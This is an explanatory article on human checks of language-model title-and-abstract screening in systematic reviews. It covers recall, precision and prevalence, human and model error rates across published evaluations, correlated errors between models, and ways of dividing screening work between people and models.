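# Human checks on language-model screening of titles and abstracts in systematic reviews

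## What screening is and why its errors are hard to see

A systematic review collects all the research on one question and appraises it by criteria set in advance. Clinicians and policy makers rely on such reviews because a single trial can mislead, and because an author who picks studies freely can pick the ones that support a preferred conclusion. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite an estimate of 28,959 reviews published in 2014, up from 1,024 in 1991.

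For a systematic review, reviewers search several databases with broad queries, because a narrow query misses studies that use different words. Most of the results are therefore irrelevant. Each result is a *record*, the title and abstract of one publication. In *title and abstract screening*, reviewers compare each record with the review's criteria and either exclude it or keep it. They then read the full text of every record they kept and decide again. A *relevant record* is one that careful experts would keep during title and abstract screening. An *eligible study* is one that still meets the criteria after someone has read its full text.

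Only a small share of the records found by a search end up in the review. For *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026) narrowed 1,589 search results to 34 papers. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which describes a browser tool for screening, cites field data in which the median review had 2,928 records to screen. Typically, 8% of the records went on to full-text reading and 1% reached the final synthesis.

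Screening takes time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 minutes per record for each reader, so a search that returns 12,500 records would take one reader almost 190 hours to screen. In *Using GPT API Models as Second Screeners of Titles and Abstracts*, Vembye (2024) says screening takes three to five months in a typical review by his group at VIVE, the Danish Center for Social Science Research.

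### Why two people usually read each record

People overlook things, and they read the same criterion differently. The usual remedy is *double screening*, in which two people judge every record independently and then settle their disagreements. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* specifies that they should also be blind to each other's ratings. The evidence-synthesis organisation JBI, in *4.2.6 Selection of studies*, asks for two or more independent reviewers at both steps, with consensus or a third reviewer to settle disputes. Cochrane, which publishes health-care reviews, is a little less strict. Its standard in *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires two people to decide independently on a study's final inclusion, but makes a second person desirable rather than mandatory for the first pass through titles and abstracts.

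*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* estimates that using one reader instead of two saves about 60% of the screening time. The saving is more than half, presumably because a single reader has no disagreements to settle. To reduce screening time, Vembye, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping one person and replacing the other with a language model, which they tested on three psychological reviews in *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners*. A model in this role is called a *second screener*.

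### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

Take an invented review. Its search yields 12,500 records, of which 250 are relevant. That share, 2%, is the *prevalence*. Experts label 2,500 of the records for a *local test*, a comparison of the model with expert decisions on records from the review at hand, made before the full run. The model then screens the other 10,000, with this result:

| | Model keeps | Model excludes | Total |
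|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant records | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Irrelevant records | 1,470 | 8,330 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,654 | 8,346 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps, here 184 of 200, or 92%. *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant records that a screener excludes, here 8,330 of 9,800, or 85%. *Precision* is the share of kept records that are relevant, here 184 of 1,654, or 11%. The 16 relevant records in the "excludes" column are *false exclusions*.

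The 11% precision is low mostly because few of the records are relevant. Precision depends on prevalence because it combines rows of the table, while recall and specificity each use only one. If 10% of the 10,000 records were relevant and the model had the same recall and specificity, it would keep 920 relevant and 1,350 irrelevant records, and precision would rise to 41%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. The model in the table scores 85%, but a program that excluded every record without reading it would score 98% and miss every relevant study.

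### Why false exclusions disappear

When screening wrongly keeps a record, someone later opens the full text, sees that the study does not fit, and drops it. The review's conclusions stay the same, but the extra reading takes time. Wang and colleagues cite seven minutes per full text, so the 1,470 irrelevant records would take one reader about 170 hours if all of them went straight to full-text reading.

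No later step catches a false exclusion. The 16 lost records are among 8,346 exclusions, about one in 520, so a reviewer who read 100 random exclusions would have more than an 80% chance of finding none of them. An *exclusion audit*, a planned human reading of a random sample of exclusions, therefore needs more than 100 records. Although 99.8% of the exclusions are correct, that figure is very misleading because the run lost 8% of the relevant records.

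Missed studies are occasionally found another way, such as through a colleague or a reference list. In *Using OpenAI’s GPT API models for Title and Abstract Screening*, his guide to the screening software AIscreenR, Vembye (2026) warns that the rest can cause substantial bias if they differ systematically from the studies found. There is little direct evidence of how missed studies affect a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* mentions only two earlier evaluations that examined this. In one, single screening with the help of ranking software changed no conclusions, and in the other, single screening changed them substantially in three of six cases.

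Research on screening has the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that when both people in a pair exclude a record, it drops out of the process and nobody can check whether they were wrong. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared human and model screening of 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. A record went to full-text reading if any of four screening procedures, two human and two automated, kept it. All four excluded 209 records, and the full texts of another 63 were unobtainable. Any eligible study among those 272 is missing from the denominator of every recall in the paper, so Figalová and colleagues call their figures "operational" recall. Leaving out eligible studies that all four procedures excluded can only raise the recall reported for those procedures, because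 each such study would have counted as a miss for all of them.

### Agreement with people and recovery of eligible studies

Evaluations of screening use two measures that are easy to confuse. *Agreement* is how closely a screener's decisions match those people made on the same titles and abstracts. *Recovery* is the share of studies ultimately judged eligible that the screener kept.

Figalová and colleagues show that screeners can often disagree about which records to keep and still find a similar share of the eligible studies. The review lead screened all 1,131 records alone, and four trained assistants divided the same records among themselves. The lead and the team agreed on whether to keep a record in only 72.8% of cases, yet each found between 82.3% and 82.9% of the 316 studies that proved eligible.

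The 92% in the invented review measures agreement, since its relevant records are the ones that experts would keep on title and abstract. Suppose that 25 of those 200 records turn out to be eligible, roughly the one in eight that the field data above would suggest. The 16 false exclusions might include none of those 25 or might all be among them, so recovery could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Eligible studies presumably tend to have clearer abstracts, which would put the true figure near the top of that range, but the 92% does not guarantee it. Agreement can also be lower than recovery. If cautious people keep a vague abstract and then drop the study at full text, a model that excluded it at once scores lower on agreement, but its recovery is unaffected.

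### Chat windows, APIs and older ranking software

In a chat window, a reviewer pastes in abstracts or uploads a file and reads the reply. With an API (application programming interface), the reviewer's own program sends the records to the model with the same instructions each time and stores every answer in a table. According to Vembye's guide, this removes the copying and pasting, lets requests run in parallel (in theory 30,000 records a minute), and makes it easy to compare two models. The program can also send the same record ten times and keep it if enough of the answers are "include". The cut-off is called the *threshold*, and it can also be applied to a score that the model gives. If the score is a stated confidence, *score calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right.

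In *How to Use Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) Models as Reliable Second Screeners*, Vembye (2026) also argues that models accessed through an API screen better than ChatGPT does. The studies he cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about 2026 models. Control and record-keeping are stronger reasons to use the API.

Screening software is much older than language models, and the earlier tools worked differently. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) describes one such tool, ASReview, which was used to find studies for that review. Reviewers label a record as relevant or irrelevant, the software updates its ranking of the records, and the reviewers label another. They continue until they meet a stopping rule, a criterion set in advance for when they can be confident enough that they have seen every relevant record.

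Such software needs labels from the current review before it can rank records, and it outputs the order in which to read them. A language model needs only the criteria in plain words, and it can return a decision on every record. Ranking software can cause reviewers to miss relevant records that fall below the point where they stopped reading, whereas any single exclusion by a language model may be wrong. Michelle Swab notes in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association* that, as of July 2025, even the older ranking tools were not recommended for Cochrane reviews when they eliminated records automatically, because safe stopping rules still needed work.

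### How often people miss relevant records

Is a recall of 92% good? That depends on how people do, and people do worse than most reviewers would like to think.

The VIVE group used a meta-analytic model to average the performance of individual screeners across 22 reviews with double screening. Vembye (2024), in *Using GPT API models for title and abstract screening in high-quality reviews*, reported that the typical second screener had a specificity of 98% (95% interval 96.6 to 99.0) and a recall of 78.2%. In his 2026 workshop, he gave 78.2% as the recall of the group's student assistants (interval 74.7 to 81.7) and 88.1% as that of its researchers (82.3 to 93.1). In data from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, restricted to records that two researchers had screened, average recall was 83.9% (73.7 to 92.0). The intervals for the Danish and Norwegian researchers overlap widely, so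 the difference between them may be noise.

In the invented review, an assistant with a recall of 0.782 would miss about 44 of the 200 relevant records and a VIVE researcher about 24, compared with the model's 16. This comparison is uncertain because Vembye does not state on his slides whether screeners were judged against the pair's settled verdict on the abstract or the outcome of full-text reading. If it was the pair's verdict, each screener helped set the standard they were judged against, and their true recall is probably lower. The group still based its benchmark scheme for judging models on human figures of this kind.

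The most quoted human error rate, 10.76% (95% interval 7.43 to 14.09), is easy to misread as the share of relevant studies that screeners miss. Wang and colleagues calculated it from 25 reviews at one American centre, with 139,467 records and two independent readers for each record. They counted every decision that disagreed with the final list of included studies, so the figure combines false exclusions with records wrongly kept. Their other numbers allow a rough limit on the share of false exclusions. Only 5.48% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two readers must have kept each of these for it to be included. False exclusions therefore made up at most half of the decisions on those records, or 2.74% of all decisions. This means that at least about three quarters of the errors were decisions to keep records that were later excluded on full text.

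In the randomized trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues gave each of 280 volunteers from 60 countries 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic, and compared their 24,942 decisions with two published reviews. Single screeners had a recall of 86.6% (95% interval 80.6 to 91.2), and pairs reached 97.5% (95.1 to 98.8). The gain from pairing is close to what independent errors would produce. If each member independently misses 13.4% of relevant records, and the pair keeps whatever either member keeps, the pair should miss 1.8%. The pairs actually missed 2.5%, which suggests that everybody misses a few of the same abstracts.

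Results from other studies vary widely around these values. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review that tested volunteer screeners on 10,198 records, found that the volunteers kept 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%) after a training module with only five practice records. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* brings together three older studies in which human screeners' recall ranged from 47% to 90%. Experience seems to help. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* excluded evaluations that relied on students or novices, and the median share of missed studies across its 23 single screenings was only 5%, although the highest was 58%.

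A model with 92% recall compares well with most single screeners but badly with the pair of screeners it would replace if it screened alone. At the 97.5% recall found in the Gartlehner trial, a pair would have missed 5 of the 200 relevant records in the hypothetical review.

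## How accurately language models screen, and why results differ between reviews

In some recent tests, models have exceeded the 92% recall of the invented review, and in others they have missed most of the relevant records. The choice of model explains little of this variation. The same model can do well on one review and badly on another, mostly because reviews differ in their criteria, their records, the instructions given to the model and the human decisions used to score it.

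### A benchmark of 24 software engineering reviews

SESR-Eval contains 34,528 records from 24 published software engineering reviews, along with the original reviewers' screening decision for each record. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) used it to compare eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had collected the older models' results 18 months earlier. To avoid an estimated cost of $6,500, they ran six of the eight newer models on only a sample of 1,726 records.

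They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which condenses all four cells of a screening table into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP (true positives) is the number of relevant records the model kept, TN the number of irrelevant records it excluded, FP the number of irrelevant records it kept, and FN the number of relevant records it excluded (false exclusions). A score of 1 means perfect screening, 0 means the decisions were unrelated to relevance, and a negative score means the screener did worse than chance.

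The invented run has 184, 8,330, 1,470 and 16 in those cells, which gives an MCC of 0.29. That looks poor for a screener with 92% recall because its precision is low. If 10% of the records were relevant instead of 2%, the same recall and specificity would give an MCC of 0.55. An MCC therefore means little on its own and is more useful for comparing models on the same records.

On the sample, the average MCC across the 24 reviews was 0.347 for the older models and 0.365 for the newer ones. This small gain depends on averaging by review, which gives a review with 19 sampled records as much weight as one with 225. When Huotala and colleagues pooled all the records instead, the older models scored higher, at 0.433 against 0.412.

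Recall was worse in the newer models, which missed an average of 59% of the relevant records in the pooled sample, compared with 49% for the older models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pooled MCC of all 15 models, 0.46, yet it missed 62% of the relevant records. GPT-4o scored 0.44 and missed 36%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher because it was more precise. Three quarters of the records it kept were relevant, compared with half for GPT-4o. MCC gives both kinds of error equal weight, but wrongly excluding a record does far more harm in screening than wrongly keeping one, so a review team would have been better off with GPT-4o. The newer models seem to have become stricter rather than worse at telling records apart, and a more lenient prompt or threshold might undo the added strictness.

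The benchmark may understate what the newer models can do. Six of the eight ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, and none of them received examples of correct decisions. However, the two that ran at higher effort, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not screen noticeably better than the rest. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, and the benchmark does not show whether models released since summer 2026 screen any better.

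Results varied far more between reviews than between models. Nine models screened the full 34,528 records, and their average MCCs lay between 0.27 and 0.31. For single reviews, with the nine models taken together, MCC ranged from −0.11 to 0.64. Recall was 82% in the best review and 15% in the worst, a review of how developers build minimum viable products (basic first versions of software).

In two of the 24 lists, every record is relevant, which leaves the MCC undefined, and Huotala and colleagues counted it as zero for every model. No broad search returns only relevant records, so somebody had presumably filtered those lists beforehand, and the records left after filtering are probably harder to judge than raw search results. But filtering cannot fully explain the low recall, because recall still averaged only about 55% in the eight reviews where at most 10% of the records were relevant,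 as one would expect from an ordinary search.

### Higher recall in medicine, with exceptions

Tests on medical reviews often show far better results. With the prompt templates of Cao and colleagues, recall was 97.7% and specificity 85.2%. Pairs of people reached about the same recall, 97.5%, in the Gartlehner trial. At the rates Cao and colleagues report, the model in the invented review would wrongly exclude 5 relevant records instead of 16, and would keep almost the same number of irrelevant ones.

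Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on five medical reviews from one department in Bangkok. They compared the models' selections with the studies that people judged eligible after reading the full text, so the results measure how well the models found those studies.

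| Review topic | Records | Eligible studies | Kept by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kept by Llama 3.1 | Kept by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 3,055 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Prevention of osteoporotic fractures | 572 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 36 |
| High- or moderate-intensity statins | 2,890 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Cost-utility of heart failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 56 |
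| All five | 10,819 | 181 | 179 | 176 | 148 |

In the pooled results from the five reviews, Gemini recovered 99% of the eligible studies, Llama 97% and Qwen 82%. Specificity was 94% for Gemini, 92% for Llama and 98% for Qwen. The study appeared in August 2026, but Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from February 2025 and the other two models from 2024.

The individual rows are less reliable than the totals, because finding 18 out of 18 relevant records is still compatible with a true recall of about 81%. The prompts were also written more carefully than the benchmark's. Looareesuwan and colleagues rewrote the prompt for each review with the lead reviewers, using five records with known answers that they left out of the test. They aimed for 100% recall, however many irrelevant records were included as a result.

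Recall has also been low in some medical reviews. In an assessment on herpes zoster (shingles), it was 61%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) compared two Llama models with human decisions on 150 titles and abstracts, 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 kept 54 of the 80 (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout kept 64 (80%). Huotala and colleagues summarise two more low results. GPT-4 had a recall of 76% on more than 24,000 records from six clinical reviews, and GPT-5.1 had between 32% and 72% on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews.

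Llama 3.1 recovered 97% of the eligible studies in Bangkok, while its successor, Llama 4 Scout, found 80% of the relevant records on emergency care. This shows that a model's name and release date predict little about its screening accuracy, though the tests differ in too many ways to show that the older model is better.

### Criteria that models read too narrowly

A criterion such as "addresses mental health" leaves much more room for interpretation than one such as "written in English". Researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Water Research encountered this problem in *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026). They tested models on 500 random records from a review of urban green space and mental health in low- and middle-income countries. Two people had screened these records independently and kept 8. GPT-4.1 and Claude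 3.5 Sonnet each found 7 of the 8, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large each found all 8, and DeepSeek V3 found 3.

The five models made seven false exclusions. Four came from a narrow reading of "mental health", for instance when an abstract referred to well-being or emotions, and two from a narrow reading of the population. In the last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly classed Serbia as a high-income country. DeepSeek V3 made five of the seven false exclusions but still had the highest accuracy, 97%, because it excluded nearly everything.

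Huotala and colleagues measured how closely nine models agreed on individual criteria, using Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper was a primary study (0.965) or was about the quality of code comments (0.967). They agreed much less on whether a paper mentioned its topic only in an introductory statement (0.259) and on a criterion about products that were "mainly" hardware (0.065). Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may share a misreading. On final decisions, the models agreed closely (0.830 on the sample), but all of them missed many relevant records. This close agreement also limits what a team can gain by combining models.

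Models miss more relevant records when a review has many criteria, because a record usually has to meet all of them. If a model judges each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 77% of the relevant records pass screening. Average recall fell from 41% to 38% when Huotala and colleagues derived each decision from the newer models' answers on the individual criteria instead of asking for an overall decision.

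Clearer wording helped only slightly when Huotala and colleagues tried it on seven reviews where the models had done badly. Working by hand, they spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, turned negative wording into positive and looked up definitions of vague terms. The share of relevant records that the newer models missed fell from 88% to 83%. One exclusion criterion had mixed a language requirement with a judgement about whether an article treated prototypes methodically. After the split, the models agreed perfectly on the language but no better than before on the prototypes. Rewording can remove accidental confusion, but the models still lack the background that the original reviewers had in mind and never wrote down.

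### Questions that an abstract cannot answer

Some criteria depend on facts that an abstract seldom contains, such as the year of publication or the journal. A person looks these up in the database entry, but a model that receives only the title and abstract has to guess. Huotala and colleagues therefore removed such criteria when they reworded the criteria for the model. The Norwegian researchers left study design out of their prompt for the same reason, although the original review had used it.

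Studies differ in how they handle information missing from an abstract. Looareesuwan and colleagues told their models to treat unclear or missing information as a possible match and to exclude a record only if its abstract explicitly contradicted a criterion. For the emergency-care review, Wang, Qasem and colleagues counted a record as relevant only if it met all three criteria. This difference may account for some of the gap in recall between the two studies, though neither tested both rules on the same records.

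A lenient rule lets in irrelevant records, some of them obviously so. Llama 3.1 accepted a study of rodents for the hernia review on the grounds that it "could potentially provide insights relevant to humans". A reader can reject such a study in seconds, but nobody would have looked for a relevant study that the model had excluded.

When a record has no abstract, the model has to judge every criterion from the title. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, screened records on verbal autopsy, a method of working out causes of death from interviews with relatives. They could not retrieve abstracts for 102 of their 5,263 records, about 2%. None of the 102 was an included study, but in another review some might be. In the invented review of 10,000 records, the same share would be 200 records, about 4 of them relevant if prevalence were the same.

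### What served as the yardstick

The software engineering and medical results differ partly because they measure different things. SESR-Eval's labels are the original reviewers' screening decisions, so its recall figures measure agreement with those decisions, whereas the Bangkok study measured how many of the studies included after full-text reading the model had kept. GPT-4.1's only false exclusion in the green space test would not have counted as an error under the second measure, because the record was a study from Dhaka that the reviewers had been unsure about and excluded after reading the full text.

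Human labels also contain plain mistakes. In the verbal autopsy review, one expert screened each record, and an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, screened it again without seeing the expert's decision. The two differed on 2,104 of the 5,263 records, about 40%, sometimes only over the reason for exclusion. The model was probably wrong in most of these cases, but it picked out 11 of 14 labelling errors that Agarwal and colleagues already knew about. In a later round, an expert re-read 1,346 disagreements and changed 114 of the original decisions.

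A few such mistakes can badly distort measured recall when relevant records are rare. Suppose the experts in the invented review had wrongly marked 20 of the 9,800 irrelevant records as relevant. With 85% specificity, the model would correctly exclude 17 of the 20, but each would count as a false exclusion. Measured recall would fall from 92% to 85% because 0.2% of the irrelevant records were mislabelled.

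Correcting labels by re-reading only the records on which the expert and the model disagree tends to overstate that model's accuracy. If both make the same mistake, nobody looks at the record again, and every include-or-exclude decision that does change moves towards the model's answer.

Huotala and colleagues accept that some of SESR-Eval's labels are probably wrong and that reviewers may have used more than the title and abstract for some decisions. They doubt that these problems explain the low recall, citing related work in which the original reviewers screened new papers by hand and the models again did only modestly well.

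### How prevalence changes precision

Precision can be calculated from recall, specificity and prevalence:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The next table keeps the invented model's 92% recall and 85% specificity and changes only the share of relevant records among the 10,000.

| Prevalence | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records kept | Precision |
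|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46 | 1,493 | 3% |
| 1% | 92 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 2% | 184 | 1,470 | 11% |
| 5% | 460 | 1,425 | 24% |
| 20% | 1,840 | 1,200 | 61% |
| 50% | 4,600 | 750 | 86% |

The number of irrelevant records is nearly the same in the first row and the fourth, but the number of relevant records mixed in with them differs.

Real results follow the same pattern. In the kidney transplant review, where 0.7% of the records were eligible, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 6%. In the heart failure review, where 19% were eligible, its precision was 54%. Its specificity was lower in the heart failure review, 80% compared with 90%, so the ninefold rise in precision came from prevalence alone. In the green space test, where 1.6% of the records were relevant, precision ranged from 5% for Mistral Large to 23% for the very strict DeepSeek V3.

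Llama 4 Scout had a precision of 89% in the emergency-care review, partly because 53% of the 150 test records were relevant. With the same recall and specificity at a prevalence of 2%, only one in eight of the records it kept would be relevant. Wang, Qasem and colleagues describe the test records as a random sample, which would imply that about 1,000 of their 1,888 records were relevant, yet only 390 went on to full-text reading. They do not explain the gap. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the screening lost a great many records that the same reviewers would have kept.

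Low prevalence also leaves few relevant records on which to measure recall. The green space test had only eight, so each one counted for 12.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for DeepSeek V3's recall ran from 14% to 69%, and even the perfect scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large were compatible with a true recall of 68%. The researchers had also adjusted the prompt after looking at outputs for these same 500 records, so the results may be slightly too good.

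### Do models match people?

Language models arguably already match a typical single screener. Cao's templates and the two better models in the Bangkok study had higher recall than single screeners in the VIVE and Gartlehner data, whose recall was 78% to 88%. Even Llama 4 Scout, at 80%, did about as well as VIVE's student assistants.

This argument is limited because the people and the models mostly screened different records, and some of the human standards are low. Huotala and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 screened as well as Master's students. GPT-3.5 had a recall of 18% in that test and GPT-4 had 42%, so matching the students does not show that the models screened well. The benchmark also lacks recall figures for single human screeners on its 24 reviews, some of which may be hard for people too.

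Huotala and colleagues conclude that models are not yet reliable enough to replace people, though they may be useful alongside them. Current models probably miss no more relevant records than one careful person does if the review has clear clinical criteria and they are prompted to keep doubtful records. They may miss most of the relevant records in a review with conceptual criteria, and a team cannot predict from the published figures how well a model will screen for its own review.

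With the recall that Cao and colleagues reported, a model would wrongly exclude 5 of the 200 relevant records in the invented review. With Llama 4 Scout's recall it would exclude 40, and with the herpes zoster result, 78. A team that relied on the best of these figures and skipped its own test could underestimate its false exclusions by a factor of fifteen without noticing. The 2,500 records that the experts label contain about 50 relevant ones, and the model's decisions on those 50 are better evidence about this review than any result from another team's review.

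## Dividing the decisions between people and the model

Whether a person catches the 16 relevant records that the invented model excludes depends on how the team divides the decisions. The model can act as second screener beside one person, or it can screen first and leave people only the records it keeps. It can score the records so that two people read only the doubtful ones with middle scores. Several models can screen the same records, with a person deciding where their decisions differ. Two people can also screen everything as usual and use the model to look for records they both missed.

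The table shows the number of human readings for the 10,000 records, where one reading is one person judging one title and abstract. It excludes the experts' work on the 2,500 test records.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Records no person reads at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, no model | 20,000 | 0 |
| One person and the model | 10,000 | 0 |
| Model first, then two people | 3,308 | 8,346 |
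| Score bands | about 9,300 | about 3,700 |
| Several models, one person for disagreements | about 2,000 | about 8,000 |
| Two people, then the model | about 21,400 | 0 |

The proportions in the rows for score bands and for several models come from real reviews. In both, the software passes some of the records that no person has screened on to full-text reading, where people still see them.

### One person and the model

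Under the *either-keeps rule*, a record goes on to full-text reading if the person or the model keeps it. The team loses a relevant record only when both exclude it. If their errors are independent,

joint recall = 1 − (1 − person's recall) × (1 − model's recall)

A person with a recall of 0.78, about that of the VIVE assistants, misses 22% of the relevant records, and the model misses 8%. Their joint recall is 1 − 0.22 × 0.08, or about 98%, so together they miss 3 or 4 of the 200 relevant records. Two such assistants without a model would reach 1 − 0.22 × 0.22, or about 95%, and miss 10, so on these figures adding the model improves recall more than adding a second assistant.

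That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the person and the model miss records independently. If the person also misses all 16 records that the model misses, joint recall is 92%, the same as the model's alone, and the person's 10,000 readings have added no relevant records. If the person misses half of the 16, joint recall is 96%.

The either-keeps rule also sends more irrelevant records to full-text reading. A person who excludes 98% of irrelevant records would keep 196 of the 9,800 when working alone. Adding the model raises that to about 1,640, again assuming independent errors. A team may prefer to have somebody settle the disagreements first, which adds about 1,660 readings. But around 40 of those disagreements are relevant records that the person excluded and the model kept. If the same person settles them and never changes the original judgement, recall falls back to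 78%.

A stricter rule keeps a record only if both screeners keep it. Recall would be 0.78 × 0.92, or 72%, but only about 30 irrelevant records would get through. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, consider both rules and favour keeping a record if either screener keeps it, because this can recover studies that the person overlooked. With the stricter rule, they would at least want a third person to settle conflicts.

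This arrangement suits reviews that would normally need double screening, since a person still reads every record. The person and the model can each catch the other's false exclusions, provided the person judges each record without seeing the model's answer. Nobody looks again at the roughly 8,170 records that both exclude.

Some evidence favours pairing a human screener with another person rather than a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) cites work by Costalonga and colleagues in which pairs of people came closer to a review's final selection than pairs of one person and a machine-learning classifier. However, those were older classifiers trained on labelled records, and people had made the final selection, which may have favoured the human pairs.

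### Why screeners miss the same records

A person's errors are independent of the model's if the person is equally likely to miss a record whether or not the model missed it. Independence is unlikely in screening, because a vague abstract or a badly worded criterion can mislead both. Two language models probably share more errors than a person and a model do, because their developers trained them on much of the same text and the review team usually gives them the same prompt.

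The best data on this division come from Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They took all 23 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, repeated the searches, and removed records without abstracts, leaving 119,695 records. They used the studies that the Cochrane reviewers finally included as their standard, so recall here is the share of eligible studies recovered.

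Sanghera and colleagues first tried six models on a development set of 800 records, using five prompts that increasingly favoured inclusion and a sixth setup that showed only the title. Three human researchers screened the same 800 records and found between 72% and 78% of the eligible studies. The team then ran five of the models on the full data, each with one chosen prompt. Recall ranged from 0.756 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 1.000 for GPT-3.5.

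They also combined the models in pairs. Their published recalls, together with the 271 eligible studies in the 23 reviews, are enough to work out how many studies each pair missed under the either-keeps rule:

| Pair | Missed by the first model | Missed by the second model | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 48 | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 26 | 43 | 13 | 4 |
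| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 66 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 | 66 | 43 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 48 | 23 | 8 |

Every pair of models missed two to four times as many studies as it would have if the two models' errors were independent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from different companies, yet Claude missed 17 of the 26 studies that GPT-4o missed. Together they found 94% of the relevant studies, compared with the 98% expected if their errors were independent.

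Part of the overlap comes from pooling 23 reviews, some of which were probably hard for every model. These reviews were somewhat harder for people too, and differences in the models' recall between reviews accounted for about a fifth of the differences in human recall. Still, a person is probably a more independent check on a model than another model is. The human pairs in the Gartlehner trial missed only about 1.4 times as many records as they would have if their errors were independent, although they screened different records.

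Newer models also make overlapping errors. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) used Qwen and DeepSeek models to select full texts for a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. Neither model saw the other's answers. On a sample with 38 studies that a person had judged eligible, Qwen wrongly excluded four and DeepSeek excluded the same four plus one more. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about half a study. Eicher and da Silva conclude that agreement between models shows consistency and should not count as independent evidence that a decision is correct.

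### The 66 combinations with perfect recall

Sanghera and colleagues found 66 combinations that missed no eligible study in the development set. All of them used the either-keeps rule. Sixty paired two models, and six paired a model with a human researcher.

Probably none of the 66 pairs owed its perfect recall to combining screeners. GPT-3.5 had perfect recall by itself with the second most lenient prompt, so under the either-keeps rule, anything paired with it must have perfect recall too. Two perfect GPT-3.5 prompts would also produce exactly 66 such pairs if each were paired with three people and with six prompts for each of the five other models.

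GPT-3.5 achieved this by keeping most of the records it screened. Its specificity on the development set was 39%. The best precision among the 66 combinations was 0.458, which depended on a third of the records in that set being eligible. In the full data, only 0.23% were eligible, and the four pairs that still had perfect recall had a precision of about 0.004. They kept roughly 70,000 or more irrelevant records to find 271 studies.

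The highest precision on the full data, given as 0.145 in the paper's abstract, came from a pair of models with a recall of 69%. That pair kept a record only if both models included it. The pairs with perfect recall correctly excluded between 38% and 42% of all records. GPT-3.5 alone did as well as the best of these pairs, so adding a second model did not improve the result.

The full data do not provide a fresh test of recall either, because Sanghera and colleagues chose the prompts using the same 271 eligible studies on which they later measured recall. The development set contained all of these studies and 23 excluded records from each of the 23 reviews, 529 in all. Only the specificity and precision figures are based mainly on new records.

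### Exclusion by the model alone

In the invented review, a team that lets the model screen first has 1,654 records left. Screening them takes 1,654 readings with one person and 3,308 with two, or the team could send them all straight to full-text reading. People can remove any record that the model wrongly kept, but they cannot recover the 16 relevant records that it wrongly excluded, so recall cannot exceed 92%. Human screening after the model lowers recall further. Two assistants with a recall of 0.78, using the either-keeps rule, would find about 175 of the 184 relevant records that the model kept, for an overall recall of about 88%.

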